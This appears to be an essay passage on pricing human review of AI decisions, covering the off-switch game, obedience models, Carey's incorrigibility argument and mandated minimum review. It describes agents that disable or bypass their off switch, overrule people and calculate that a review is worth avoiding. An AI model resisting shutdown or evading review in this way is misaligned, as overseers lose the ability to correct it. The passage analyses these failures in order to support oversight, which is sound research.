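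The amount worth paying therefore varies from case to case. Radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain, and worse when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent. A single price set at the average value of a radiologist's opinion would be too low for the uncertain cases and too high for the confident ones.

An agent could avoid the problem of combining the evidence by collecting the person's judgement before revealing the AI's, then using past cases to decide how much weight to give each. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might answer strategically if they knew a machine would combine their answers with its own. The prices would also change if a newer AI could read the clinical history, because the radiologists would then have less evidence that the AI lacks.

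### When the agent misjudges its own evidence

All these prices depend on the agent's estimate of how good the AI is, and the agent is often that AI. Suppose the AI in the repair-bill example has 12 cues, but the agent believes it has 24. It then calculates that the person's judgement is worth 1.5, when the correct figure is 10. At a fee of 5, it refuses a check it should have bought, so the agents that most need checking may be the least willing to pay for it.

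Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse an extreme version of this problem. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If U is the action's value to the person, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead, then deferring is worth

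E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected payoff if the person decides, and the second is the best the robot can do alone. If the person always makes the right decision, the difference is the value of the person's information, which can't be negative. It falls to zero as the robot becomes more certain of U.

The value of a person's judgement can be negative if the person sometimes makes mistakes, because the robot has to accept their decision. The next table shows the value an agent in the high-stakes example would calculate for a binding review of a proposed action. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time approves 90% of the good actions and blocks 90% of the bad ones.

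| Agent's confidence in its action | Reviewer who is always right | Reviewer who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 4 |
| 99% | 3 | −7.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | −9.7 |

If the agent is right 95% of the time but believes it is right 99% of the time, it will value a perfect reviewer at 3 instead of 15. It will also calculate that the less reliable reviewer does harm, which gives it a reason to avoid even a free review.

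Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that overconfident agents will be hard to correct. They also note that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide whether to act. Overlap weakens the incentive to accept oversight because other sources can make the person's decision seem redundant.

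### Is it better to obey or to calculate?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) explain why one might still let an agent overrule people. In their model, a robot receives orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes, and it uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If its model of the person is right, a robot that acts on its best inference does better on average than one that follows every order. The robot that acts on inference becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

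The advantage can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out features of the actions that the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

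They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done had it inferred the person's preferences from that order alone. With the kind of inference they recommend, that action should nearly always match the order. If it often doesn't, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

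Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a test inside the agent can share the agent's errors. (In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's goals by interacting with them.) Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the person orders the good action, the robot records that it predicted the order correctly. It passes the test and then keeps performing the bad action indefinitely.

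Carey's main example is a programming error. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a reversed sign makes the robot calculate 54 instead of −50. The risky action then looks better than the safe one whatever the robot learns about the person, so it gives no value to an instruction to shut down. The faulty robot causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person cannot expect to gain from using the robot, whatever instructions they give.

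The guarantees from Hadfield-Menell and Milli don't apply here because they assume the robot has the right beliefs about what the person might want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement over whether an agent's willingness to ignore a shutdown command is desirable or a flaw. For an agent that buys human judgement, the answer depends on whether anyone has tested the agent's estimates on the kind of case it faces.

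### Putting the doubt into the calculation

One solution is for the agent to allow for the possibility that its own model is wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are partly rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

Suppose the agent's model implies that the agent is right 99% of the time. The agent also allows a 10% chance that the model is unsuitable, in which case the agent would be right only 60% of the time. Its overall confidence is then 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. The value of a perfect reviewer rises from 3 to 14.7, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is worth 3.7 instead of −7.2. The agent should also average the price over several plausible values of the reviewer's reliability and of the overlap.

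This doubt can disappear too quickly. After ten correct decisions in a row, the agent would reduce the 10% chance to less than 0.1%. If those ten cases were easy, they are weak evidence of how it will do on unusual ones. The agent therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of case, and it should keep its doubt about kinds that nobody has checked.

Too much doubt can also lower the agent's payoff. If the agent is really right 99% of the time, it will pay up to 3.7 for a binding review that lowers its expected payoff by 7.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but eventually made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

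The agent also cannot allow for every possible error. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible world and goal is intractable, and that designers will have to use approximations that may themselves contain mistakes. In the example of the reversed sign, the robot was uncertain about the person's preferences, but not about the formula that turned those preferences into payoffs.

### Fixing a minimum of human review

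The alternative is to require some reviews whatever the agent calculates. A developer could have people check a random 5% of decisions, along with every action that would be hard to undo. The agent could still buy more reviews, but it couldn't cancel these.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 high-stakes decisions and believes it is right 99% of the time, but is actually right 95% of the time. A perfect reviewer charges 5 per decision. The agent values each review at 3, so it buys none and forgoes a net gain of 10 per decision, or 10,000 in total. Checking a random 50 decisions afterwards would cost 250. The checks would find at least two mistakes 72% of the time, compared with 9% if the agent's estimate were right. Finding them wouldn't undo the mistakes, but would give the developer good reason to lower the agent's confidence and have it recalculate how much to pay for reviews.

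If the agent's estimate was right, the 250 is the cost of confirming it. A small sample can miss rare mistakes, and a reviewer who shares the agent's errors won't notice them. If the reviewer misses half of the agent's mistakes, a true error rate of 5% will look like 2.5%. The developer should therefore choose reviewers who have different evidence, or check some decisions against what happened later.

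Reviews before an action can prevent harm, but reviewers' mistakes can also cause losses. If the agent is right 99% of the time and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has the final say, the review loses 7.2 per decision, plus the fee. Developers should reserve binding reviews for actions where a mistake would be far worse than a delay, and could let a second person settle disagreements.

A fixed rule also has to work when the agent would prefer to avoid it. Carey shows that forcing the robot to obey a shutdown command solves the reversed-sign problem. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot will bypass the off switch if it can, and the expected payoff is then negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help, because even a correctly programmed robot then shuts down instead of working. Carey recommends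 a small, separate module whose code people can verify, and an agent with no incentive to remove or bypass it. He leaves open how to design such an agent.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single reward can't meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every situation the paper considers. It proposes ranking the agent's goals instead, so that the agent considers its task only after it has met its safety requirements. The agent then can't justify avoiding a review, however large a gain it expects on the task. The drawback is that it must give up the gain even when its estimate is right.

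*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent that learns a person's goals will accept shutdown without such a rule. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. An agent that consults people because they have evidence it lacks doesn't meet the second condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply when their judgement is most valuable.
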